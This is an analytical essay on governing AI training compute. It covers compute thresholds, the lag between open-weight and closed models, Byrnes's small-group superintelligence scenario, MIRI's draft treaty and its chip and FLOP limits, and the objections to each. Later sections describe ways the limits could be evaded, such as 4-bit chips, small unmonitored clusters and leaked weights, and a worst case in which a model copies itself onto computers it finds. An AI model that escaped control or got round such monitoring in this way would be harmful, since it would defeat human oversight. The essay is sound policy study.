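Hooker's critics concede much of this. Ansari describes Pistillo and colleagues as more sympathetic to thresholds than Hooker is, but they agree that governments also need to test what models can do and monitor them after release. Erben and colleagues have written the most detailed technical defence of the EU's threshold, including methods for measuring and updating it, and they acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem of compute used at inference. Hooker's critics argue, in effect, that a crude measure available before training is still worth having because the better measures only work on a finished model.

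I think compute thresholds are useful for runs near the frontier. In any given year, the models trained with the most compute have usually been among the most capable, so a threshold that singles them out will include most of the models that deserve attention. Thresholds don't help with small runs, and neither their supporters nor their critics have a method for identifying dangerous small runs before training.

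The threshold is hard to update because there are good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary models every year, so Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and California's yearly review is meant to keep its definition at the frontier. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability, so there is also reason to lower the threshold. If an ability first appeared in a training run of 10^26 FLOP, algorithms that improved 3-fold a year would bring it within reach of a 10^24 run in 4.2 years, and a 6-fold yearly improvement would do so in 2.6 years. Over that period, a regulator who wants to keep the ability from spreading should cut the threshold a hundredfold, even though one who wants to monitor the most advanced companies should raise it.

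Some of Hooker's allies would replace FLOP with a broader measure that includes a model's tested abilities. That would be a better guide to danger and would end the dispute over where to set the threshold, but officials can only test a model that already exists and that someone has reported to the government.

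## Whether large developers would get there first

Present laws and monitoring would probably miss a 10^24 FLOP training run, but governments might already know by then how dangerous such a run could be. Premise 6 is that they will not have learned this from an earlier, larger run. If a big company trains the first dangerous system with 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP in a publicly known data centre, governments will have time to act before a small group can train its own.

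### Why better methods help large developers first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the main reason to expect a warning. It distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. An improvement that lets a university reproduce last year's best model therefore also lets a large developer surpass this year's.

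In their notation, p = f(b), where p is a model's performance, b is the compute used to train it, and f is the state of the art in methods. Better methods raise f for everyone, but the developer with the largest b still gets the largest p. If a dangerous ability appears above a certain p, large developers reach it first, companies with moderate budgets later, and individuals last.

This version assumes that everyone has the same methods, spends a constant amount and uses only models they trained themselves. In practice, differences in methods and spending favour large developers even more. They have raised their spending much faster than anyone else, and they adopt published ideas at once while keeping many of their own private. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Large developers can also test far more ideas, since most of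 their research compute goes on experiments. Pilz and colleagues expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually work on better algorithms and chips for their owners, widening their lead. By 2026 large developers were using AI in their own research.

Large developers might not always get there first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousand times less than GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A large general-purpose model might not reveal such a danger beforehand. Large developers can also lose their lead when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did in recognising handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s.

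A large developer might also fail to notice that its model has a dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues point out that some of these abilities may become apparent only after many people have access to the model. Governments therefore get a warning only if the developer tests for the ability and reports it.

### How long the warning lasts

The warning lasts from the day a large developer has a dangerous ability until someone who would misuse that ability also has it. One measure of that interval is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index, which combines many tests of ability, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate was three months and 7 points.

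The gap is longer for hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

If open-weight developers publish a dangerous model four to seven months after a closed one appears, governments would struggle to respond before then. New York's law on frontier models takes effect more than nine months after the governor signed it, not counting the time the legislature took to pass it. Once a dangerous model is public, the compute needed to train one from scratch hardly matters.

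The open-weight lag doesn't show how soon a small group could train its own model, because companies with large clusters also train the leading open-weight models. If the first dangerous system took 10^28 FLOP, a group with 10^24 FLOP would have to wait for the compute requirement to fall 10,000-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an expected fall of about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. If that rate continued, the wait would be about three years, or between less than two and 13 years across the range.

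The warning period could therefore last years if developers keep the parameters of dangerous models to themselves, or months if they publish them, and a theft could end it in a day. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues want developers to share dangerous models only with approved researchers and to tell governments early what the models can do.

### Byrnes's small group

Steven Byrnes expects no such warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes a small group that develops a new kind of AI, modelled on how the brain learns. For years it attracts little attention because language models do everything better. Then, within two years at most, and possibly within a single training run, it becomes superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in nearly every field. He guesses this last stage would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*,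 a scenario in which companies reach superintelligence by improving language models, puts the equivalent figure in the millions.

Byrnes thinks training would take a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s at full speed could do that in 23 days. He also writes that a single gaming card might be enough if run for "many months", but an RTX 4090 at full speed would need more than seven years for 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so he must be assuming even less compute in that case. He expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such a system once they knew how.

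His main evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He regards it as one general learning algorithm and points out that people with the same basic brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, though evolution prepared them for none of these. He infers that a fairly simple algorithm underlies human intelligence and that nobody has found it.

He expects the jump to superintelligence to be sudden because a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, so they become useful early, but he thinks it is unclear how they would get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so it would be unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do intellectual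 work that language models can't, its developers would already have solved nearly all the problems in building superintelligence. They could then enlarge it, speed it up and copy it.

Byrnes also explains why the public would see little of this. A group that needs only a few chips doesn't have to attract investors or sell a product, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by releasing it. He expects the main ideas to come from researchers who publish experiments on small models, so some of the early work would be public. But he thinks regulators would have little reason to worry about those papers, especially since many of these researchers present their work as a safer alternative to language models.

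### Objections to the scenario

The simplest objection is that somebody would already have found a much better method, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in potentially very profitable technologies. In reply, he points to simple ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases, and to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that remained unsolved for decades despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but not that there is one left to discover in AI.

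A commenter on the essay gave a better answer, which is that until recently few researchers could afford to test a brain-like algorithm with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Assuming 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the commenter estimated that this would cost about $200,000 in 2025 and expected the price to fall to $30,000 in five years, although H100 rental prices have since stopped falling. Even so, the commenter wouldn't put the probability of human-level AI within ten years above about 25 per cent on these grounds alone.

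The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the fullest case for gradual progress. Greenblatt argues that before anyone has a complete version of the new method, people will get useful results by combining worse versions with language models. An early version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best experts, so only someone with a large cluster could train it. Greenblatt expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to have automated a large part of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

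Greenblatt also questioned whether a simple core implies quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field took years to develop it. Based on Go, he estimated that a system far better than the best human needs 30 to 300 times as much training compute as one that matches a skilled human. If a run of 10^24 FLOP produced a system as capable as a skilled adult, the superhuman version would take 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At the H100 prices used earlier, that would cost roughly $50 million to $500 million, far more than a small group could afford.

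Byrnes answered that AI researchers can't borrow much from the brain to improve language models, because they already use most of its other tricks and the one they lack is the cortex's algorithm. He also thinks adding imitation would make a brain-like learner worse. A person who hears a puzzling remark usually asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to produce the same remark in the same situation.

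Another commenter argued from evolution, which improves brains in small steps that each have to be useful. If the brain's algorithm combines, say, twenty innovations, researchers might find a few, build something moderately intelligent, and then need a long time to find the rest. A reply compared this to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This is a good answer to the argument from evolution and shows how success could be sudden, but it gives no reason to expect a small group to add the last part.

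Greenblatt's point about early inefficiency is harder to answer. New AI methods have usually been expensive at first and cheaper later, as when DeepSeek's R1 overtook GPT-4 at mathematics. Byrnes expects his small group to do this work while nobody is paying attention. His AlphaZero analogy doesn't support this, because DeepMind, which built AlphaZero, is one of the best-funded laboratories in the field. Byrnes also compared today's language models to the weaker Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. Greenblatt replied that, if so, language models should automate a good deal of human work before anything replaces them. Governments would then already be paying close attention to AI.

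One commenter gave a probability of about 3 per cent that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. Byrnes describes a broader event, since he allows up to two years and doesn't limit the group to 32 chips. The same commenter gave about 10 per cent to a sudden jump equal to two years of AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in compute, before AI can do all AI research by itself.

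### The largest recent jump

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, gives an idea of how large the gain from a single discovery can be. Most language models before it were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 103 transformers with 127 models of other designs. They estimated that the older designs needed 7.2 times as much training compute to match the transformer, a gain equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The 95 per cent range is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7 times.

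Other estimates are mostly higher. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that the transformer needed 9 times less compute than a leading translation system from the year before, and 61 times less than one from three years before. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both kinds of network and found a 7.9-fold gap for a modest target and a 29-fold gap for a more demanding one. At the amounts of compute typical of 2017, they put the gap at 77-fold. They also attribute a 60-fold estimate to Ho and colleagues, whose own paper gives 7.2.

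Byrnes's scenario needs a much larger jump in efficiency than any of these. The largest training run on record, GPT-6 Astra's, used nearly 10^27 FLOP and did not produce a superintelligence. If 2 × 10^22 FLOP can, the new method is at least 50,000 times as efficient. That gain is about 650 times the highest estimate for the transformer. Byrnes would reply that no amount of compute will turn language models into a superintelligence, so the efficiency of the two methods can't be compared. He may be right, but then no past discovery in AI is a precedent for the new method.

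Byrnes draws a different lesson from the history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text, better learning algorithms have improved language models' efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He attributes much of the apparent progress to better data and to improvements that exploit particular hardware. If researchers exhaust a method's possible gains that quickly, a brain-like method might also mature soon after its discovery. Byrnes calls this weak evidence and writes that he has no experience training language models.

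The transformer also became more valuable with scale. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), older networks are more efficient than transformers at low compute, so researchers who could run only tiny experiments might have rejected the transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts many past improvements to language models as scale-dependent.

Large developers have an advantage in finding such methods. Suppose a brain-like algorithm outperforms existing ones only in training runs of 10^22 FLOP. A group with ten H100s running at half speed would need 23 days for each test, while a developer with 100,000 of them could run 10,000 tests in the same time. But the advantages of some scale-dependent methods can be seen in small runs. Training the base model in the original transformer paper took only 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than an hour on one H100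 at full speed.

### Two imagined discoveries

The table compares a large developer that can afford a run of 10^27 FLOP with a group of ten people who can afford 10^24. It shows how much compute each would have needed to match its own result with the old methods.

| Discovery | Large developer | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 | 10^24 |
| 5-fold saving, which its discoverers publish | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^24 |
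| 500-fold saving, which the group keeps private | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 500-fold saving, after it leaks | 5 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^26 |

Suppose a dangerous ability would need 2 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods, twice as much as the large developer has. After researchers publish a 5-fold saving, the ability needs 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the large developer can reach it immediately. The group of ten still needs 400 times as much compute as it has. It would reach the ability in about two years if the requirement fell 20-fold a year, or in a little over three if it fell 6-fold. A 5-fold saving is about as big as the lower estimates for the transformer. In this case the warning works as Pilz and colleagues describe.

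The private 500-fold saving is more dangerous, but not quite enough to put the group ahead. Its run of 10^24 FLOP now matches xAI's 5 × 10^26 FLOP run for Grok 4, which is still half of what the large developer can do. The group could reach the dangerous ability with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 520 H100s six months and cost $6.4 million. The large developer would get there at roughly the same time, in about five months with no new ideas, if the training compute of leading developers keeps growing fivefold a year.

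The group would have a better chance of getting there first with an ability further beyond the frontier. An ability that needs 10^28 FLOP with the old methods would take the group 2 × 10^25 FLOP, costing about $32 million, while the large developer would need almost a year and a half of growth to reach it. If the group raised the money, it could finish months ahead, and governments would have had no warning of the ability from anyone else. The saving puts a small group ahead only when it exceeds the ratio between the two budgets, which here is a thousand.

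The group's secret might be hard to keep, since any of its ten members could join a large company or publish it. A leak would return the lead to the large developer and make its next model far more powerful than governments had expected. Byrnes thinks progress would become even more sudden once others knew how the method worked. After a leak, governments might learn of the danger from a large developer, but with very little time to act on the warning.

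All of this assumes that large developers keep scaling up. If a government responds to a warning by halting large training runs, it also removes the compute advantage that made the warning likely. If every developer has to stay below 10^24 FLOP, large developers can no longer outspend the others on compute, and a developer with even a private 5-fold efficiency gain would be ahead. Pilz and colleagues see a related problem with a voluntary pause among the leading companies. During the pause, training keeps getting cheaper for everyone else, so more groups become able to build the dangerous system.

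## Proposals for governing small training runs

A government that halted only large training runs would leave small developers free to catch up. The most detailed plan for restricting both large and small runs comes from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The team accepts that neither government is ready to sign, so it also describes smaller steps that could lead to the treaty.

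### The limits in the draft agreement

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Before a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to give an international technical body its training code and access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to check that the run would use only methods on an approved list and approve it in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

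To enforce these limits, governments would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if they worked on the same job. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. People could keep smaller clusters without monitoring.

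Scher and colleagues set the chip limit at 16 H100s partly because of how long they would take to reach the FLOP limits. With 8-bit arithmetic at half speed, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. With 16-bit arithmetic, 10^24 FLOP would take four years. But the draft measures a chip's capacity by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each operation, so newer chips that are good at 4-bit arithmetic could stay within the chip limit and reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year.

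How well the limits would stop a brain-like training run depends on where the compute used in a human lifetime falls in Carlsmith's range. At 10^22 FLOP, someone using 8-bit arithmetic could finish the run in a week on unmonitored chips. At 10^24, the run would take two years on those chips, or six months on an illegal cluster of about 64 H100s. At 10^26, it would take about 200 years on 16 H100s.

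### Why MIRI chose these numbers

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, the brain-lifetime figure, but Scher and colleagues chose that threshold by looking at existing models. In August 2025, it was slightly less than developers had used for models near the frontier, such as DeepSeek-V3, and the team didn't think models trained with that much compute were dangerous. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP seemed harmless, and hobbyists were unlikely to reach that figure by accident. The team set a lower limit for further training because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of those models are available to download, so governments can't stop people from using them but might be able to prevent large changes to them.

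MIRI would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It describes the ban as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. MIRI is also betting that 10^22 FLOP won't be enough even with methods that researchers develop illegally afterwards. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

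The 16-chip limit is a compromise between safety and what inspectors could enforce. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The limit of 16 falls in that last range, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor such clusters reliably. The team may still have to lower the limit to 8. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It notes that 16 is twice the number the book had called clearly safe.

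A reader of MIRI's explanation raised the more basic objection that it might be possible to build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. One RTX 4090 could do that many operations in two weeks. Governments could hardly enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that would not depend on enforcing it. The brain is no evidence that 10^20 FLOP is enough, since that is a ten-thousandth of the lifetime figure. But it doesn't rule this out, because the lifetime figure is only an upper bound on what the best algorithm would need.

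### How quickly the limits would have to fall

Suppose a dangerous system takes just over 10^24 FLOP to train on the day the agreement starts, so the ban covers it. Better algorithms then reduce the requirement every year. The table shows how long the requirement would take to fall to various smaller amounts, at three rates of algorithmic progress that researchers have estimated. The chips run at full speed with 16-bit arithmetic.

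| Training compute | Hardware that could supply it | Years at 3-fold a year | Years at 6-fold | Years at 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | 16 H100s for a year | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 × 10^22 | One H100 for a year | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 10^22 | 16 H100s for a week | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2.6 × 10^21 | One RTX 4090 for a year | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10^20 | One H100 for just over a day | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

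For the gaming card, the requirement has to fall by a factor of 385, which takes 5.4 years if it falls threefold each year (log 385 ÷ log 3). If the dangerous system needed 10^26 FLOP at the start, every entry would be 4.2 years later at the slowest rate, 2.6 years later at the middle rate and 1.1 years later at the fastest.

To stay equally strict, the agreement would have to lower its limits at the same pace. If they fell 3-fold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would drop below a single H100 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues recognise that home computers would eventually become dangerous if this pace continued. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

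A halt would probably slow progress, though. If progress slowed to 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra assumed in 2020, the requirement would take about 23 years to fall to what a gaming card can supply. Stricter FLOP limits couldn't cause that delay, because the agreement doesn't monitor gaming cards. The draft therefore depends heavily on restricting research.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on training across scattered small clusters, and on designing or making better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

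They dislike restricting research but see no way around it, because steady progress would undermine the limits within a few years and a sudden advance like the transformer could do so with little warning. They also admit that their agreement "would not be robust" if a different approach to AI succeeded with far less compute. The draft agreement would let the technical body extend the restrictions to other kinds of AI research, including brain-inspired AI and the mapping of brain wiring, if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

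As evidence that much better algorithms are possible, Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than AI models do. But their proposed agreement limits compute, and the brain's advantage in compute is much smaller than its advantage in data.

Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum. Some of these measures have precedents. A 1946 American law made information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was produced, even by a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether that is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. In the 1990s, an international centre gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't help other countries build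 weapons.

Whether this is practical depends on how many people inspectors have to follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

The smaller figures are for frontier language models. The person who discovers how to train a brain-like system might be a neuroscientist, or work in a university department that no inspector monitors. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which is also how Byrnes describes his small group. Research restrictions would be weakest against that kind of project, but they would still make it harder for the group to publish,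 raise money or hire, and most researchers want to stay within the law.

Inspections could also spread the knowledge that the restrictions are meant to contain. Joseph Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, discusses this risk in an essay on slowing AI development that gives only his own views. If officials from rival countries examine a developer's methods to decide whether a run is safe, each country should assume that the other will learn those methods and could use them in a secret project on any chips it has hidden. The draft agreement carries this risk because inspectors from both countries would check the code of every run above 10^22 FLOP.

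### When restraint becomes infeasible

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft, later listed fifteen developments that could make such a regime impossible and rated how hard each would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need much less training compute, or models that gain dangerous abilities by running for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can copy itself and run without human help |
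| Difficult | Untracked chips in many places; chip factories in many places; training spread across small clusters; failure of research restrictions; economic dependence on AI; a more divided world or a war between major powers |
| Reversible | Owners deceiving the chip monitors; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Once a more efficient training method is public, governments can't make people forget it. Peter Barnett thinks that if progress made a single consumer GPU enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Nobody knows how much more progress that would take, or how to tell in advance when it will be too late to act, so he wants governments to act early.

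He doesn't ask for a halt to AI development now, but his proposals are meant to keep that option open. Some would affect small developers directly. One is to restrict small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres. Providers would then have records of chip use by small groups that might otherwise have trained models unseen on their own machines. The measure wouldn't recover chips that small buyers already own, and it would probably be unpopular if it extended to gaming cards.

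He also mentions a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, meant to stop developers from training across many small sites. Its effect on training a brain-like system depends on how much memory the system needs, which Cannell and Byrnes dispute. If Cannell is right that it needs about 100 terabytes, a small cluster couldn't hold it. If Byrnes is right that 10 to 100 gigabytes hold everything an adult has learned, a memory limit that allowed ordinary work would probably allow the training run too.

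### Leaked models

Byrnes argues that leaked weights could matter more than training from scratch. This would apply if a large company trained a dangerous model before the agreement took effect. Peter Barnett thinks such a model would very likely run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, and that stopping people from using it could then be effectively impossible.

The draft agreement would do little about such a leak. It allows people to run existing models and to train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues say that controlling how people run models would require more invasive measures. In 2025 they did not think that existing models were obviously capable enough to help much in building superintelligence. By 2026 large developers were using AI in their own research, so this judgement may be out of date.

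Peter Barnett's worst case is a dangerous model that can find its own computers and copy itself onto them. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet worldwide or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. He notes that even these responses might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding.

### Whether a long ban needs a police state

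Matthew Barnett thinks maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that hardware progress alone could make such a ban fail. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if governments made chips eleven times as expensive, seven to ten years of progress at that rate would cancel the increase.

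He thinks algorithmic progress would be even harder to stop, because it comes mostly from small experiments and ideas that researchers share online. To stop it, governments would have to police what people normally regard as free speech. This argument is weaker than it looks, because leading companies use large amounts of compute for experiments and the value of some improvements becomes clear only at scale. But the argument would still apply to any method that a small group could discover and test on a few chips.

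Countries would also have strong reasons to cheat. Matthew Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because each one profits from refusing to cooperate. The first country to build advanced AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He concludes that a lasting ban would probably need a world government, and perhaps a war against countries that refused to join.

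To show how intrusive enforcement might become, he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers how to stop the spread of cheap technologies that could destroy civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world where everyone must always wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. Computers monitor the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious, and the officers can send police or a drone.

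Matthew Barnett says he would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but thinks the evidence for such a catastrophe is too weak. He also worries that the damage from a police state would outlast the ban. For example, decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany, which reunified with the west in 1990.

Commenters replied that a pause doesn't have to be indefinite, and that most of the benefit of pushing for one comes from shorter or partial restrictions. One thought governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Matthew Barnett answered that he was arguing only against an indefinite pause, but he thinks temporary measures tend to last. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

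Another of his examples counts against his argument. He notes that nuclear capacity in the United States has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding restrictions. This happened without a police state, so ordinary regulation can hold back a valuable technology for decades. But a nuclear plant is impossible to hide, which makes the example much better evidence about large data centres than about small training runs.

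Scher and colleagues answer that inspectors would need to follow relatively few researchers, not the whole population. I think this works as long as training a dangerous system takes thousands of chips, because few organisations have that many. If a gaming card were enough, inspectors would have to watch millions of people, and Matthew Barnett's objection would be very strong. In the table of falling requirements, a gaming card becomes enough between one and a half and five and a half years after the agreement starts, unless the research restrictions slow progress.

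Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building catastrophically dangerous AI, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured, a group with a tenth of the compute of a leader that had paused would catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last decades, and he finds the surveillance needed to rule out every secret research project "extremely scary".

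He also estimates how much a year's delay must lower the risk of losing control of AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks immediately, he estimates that a reduction of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point is enough. He thinks this is easy to achieve for the first few years, when safety researchers can solve the simplest problems.

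### Rules that do not depend on training compute

Governments could also regulate developers, what their models can do, or how those models are used, or they could prepare society for misuse. These measures differ in how much officials need to know about a developer before the measures can have any effect.

| Measure | When it takes effect | Effect on a small developer nobody knows about |
|---|---|---|
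| Safety approval for developers | Before training or release | None, unless someone reports the developer |
| Limits on abilities | After tests of the finished model | None, because nobody tests the model |
| Licences for deployment | When others start to use the model | Some, if the developer sells it openly |
| Defences against misuse | At any time | Some, against the kinds of attack they anticipate |

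Carlsmith supports strict rules under which an AI company would have to make a detailed case that a potentially dangerous step was safe and get a neutral body's approval before taking it, much as regulators certify aircraft. The rules would cover a company that trained dangerous models with little compute, provided it was known to be working on AI. A secret group would not apply for approval, but its project would be illegal, whereas a compute threshold does not prohibit runs below it. Investors and employees might therefore stay away from the project or report it.

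Matthew Barnett suggests that AI companies should have to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to examine each company's safety, even if it used little compute. But a group willing to break the law wouldn't buy insurance, and ten people couldn't pay for a catastrophe if a court held them responsible.

Rules based on a model's abilities wouldn't go out of date when algorithms improved, but officials can apply them only to a finished model, and by then others may have copied it. These rules would be most useful for regulating known developers. If a test showed that a large company's model could help someone make a biological weapon, governments would have reason to expect smaller developers to be able to train a similar one soon.

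Matthew Barnett also likes the idea of requiring licences to deploy powerful systems. A small developer that wanted to make money would have to offer its model to customers, and officials could then find it, however little compute it had used to train the model. But the small group Byrnes describes doesn't need customers, and someone who wants to use a model in an attack won't apply for a licence.

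Defences are the only one of these measures that doesn't require finding the developer. Secure software protects a hospital in the same way whether the attacker's model took 10^20 or 10^27 FLOP to train, so defences would still help if MIRI's reader were right about 10^20. Scher and colleagues support this work but don't think it can replace a ban. They argue that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper to carry out than to prevent, and that superintelligence might invent weapons nobody has prepared for.

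Even where defenders can eventually win, Scher and colleagues expect a dangerous period in which AI systems can attack important computer systems that are not yet secure. Large developers could shorten that period by giving defenders early access to their newest models, as Pilz and colleagues suggest for dangerous models generally. That would help only if a large developer reached the dangerous ability before a small one.
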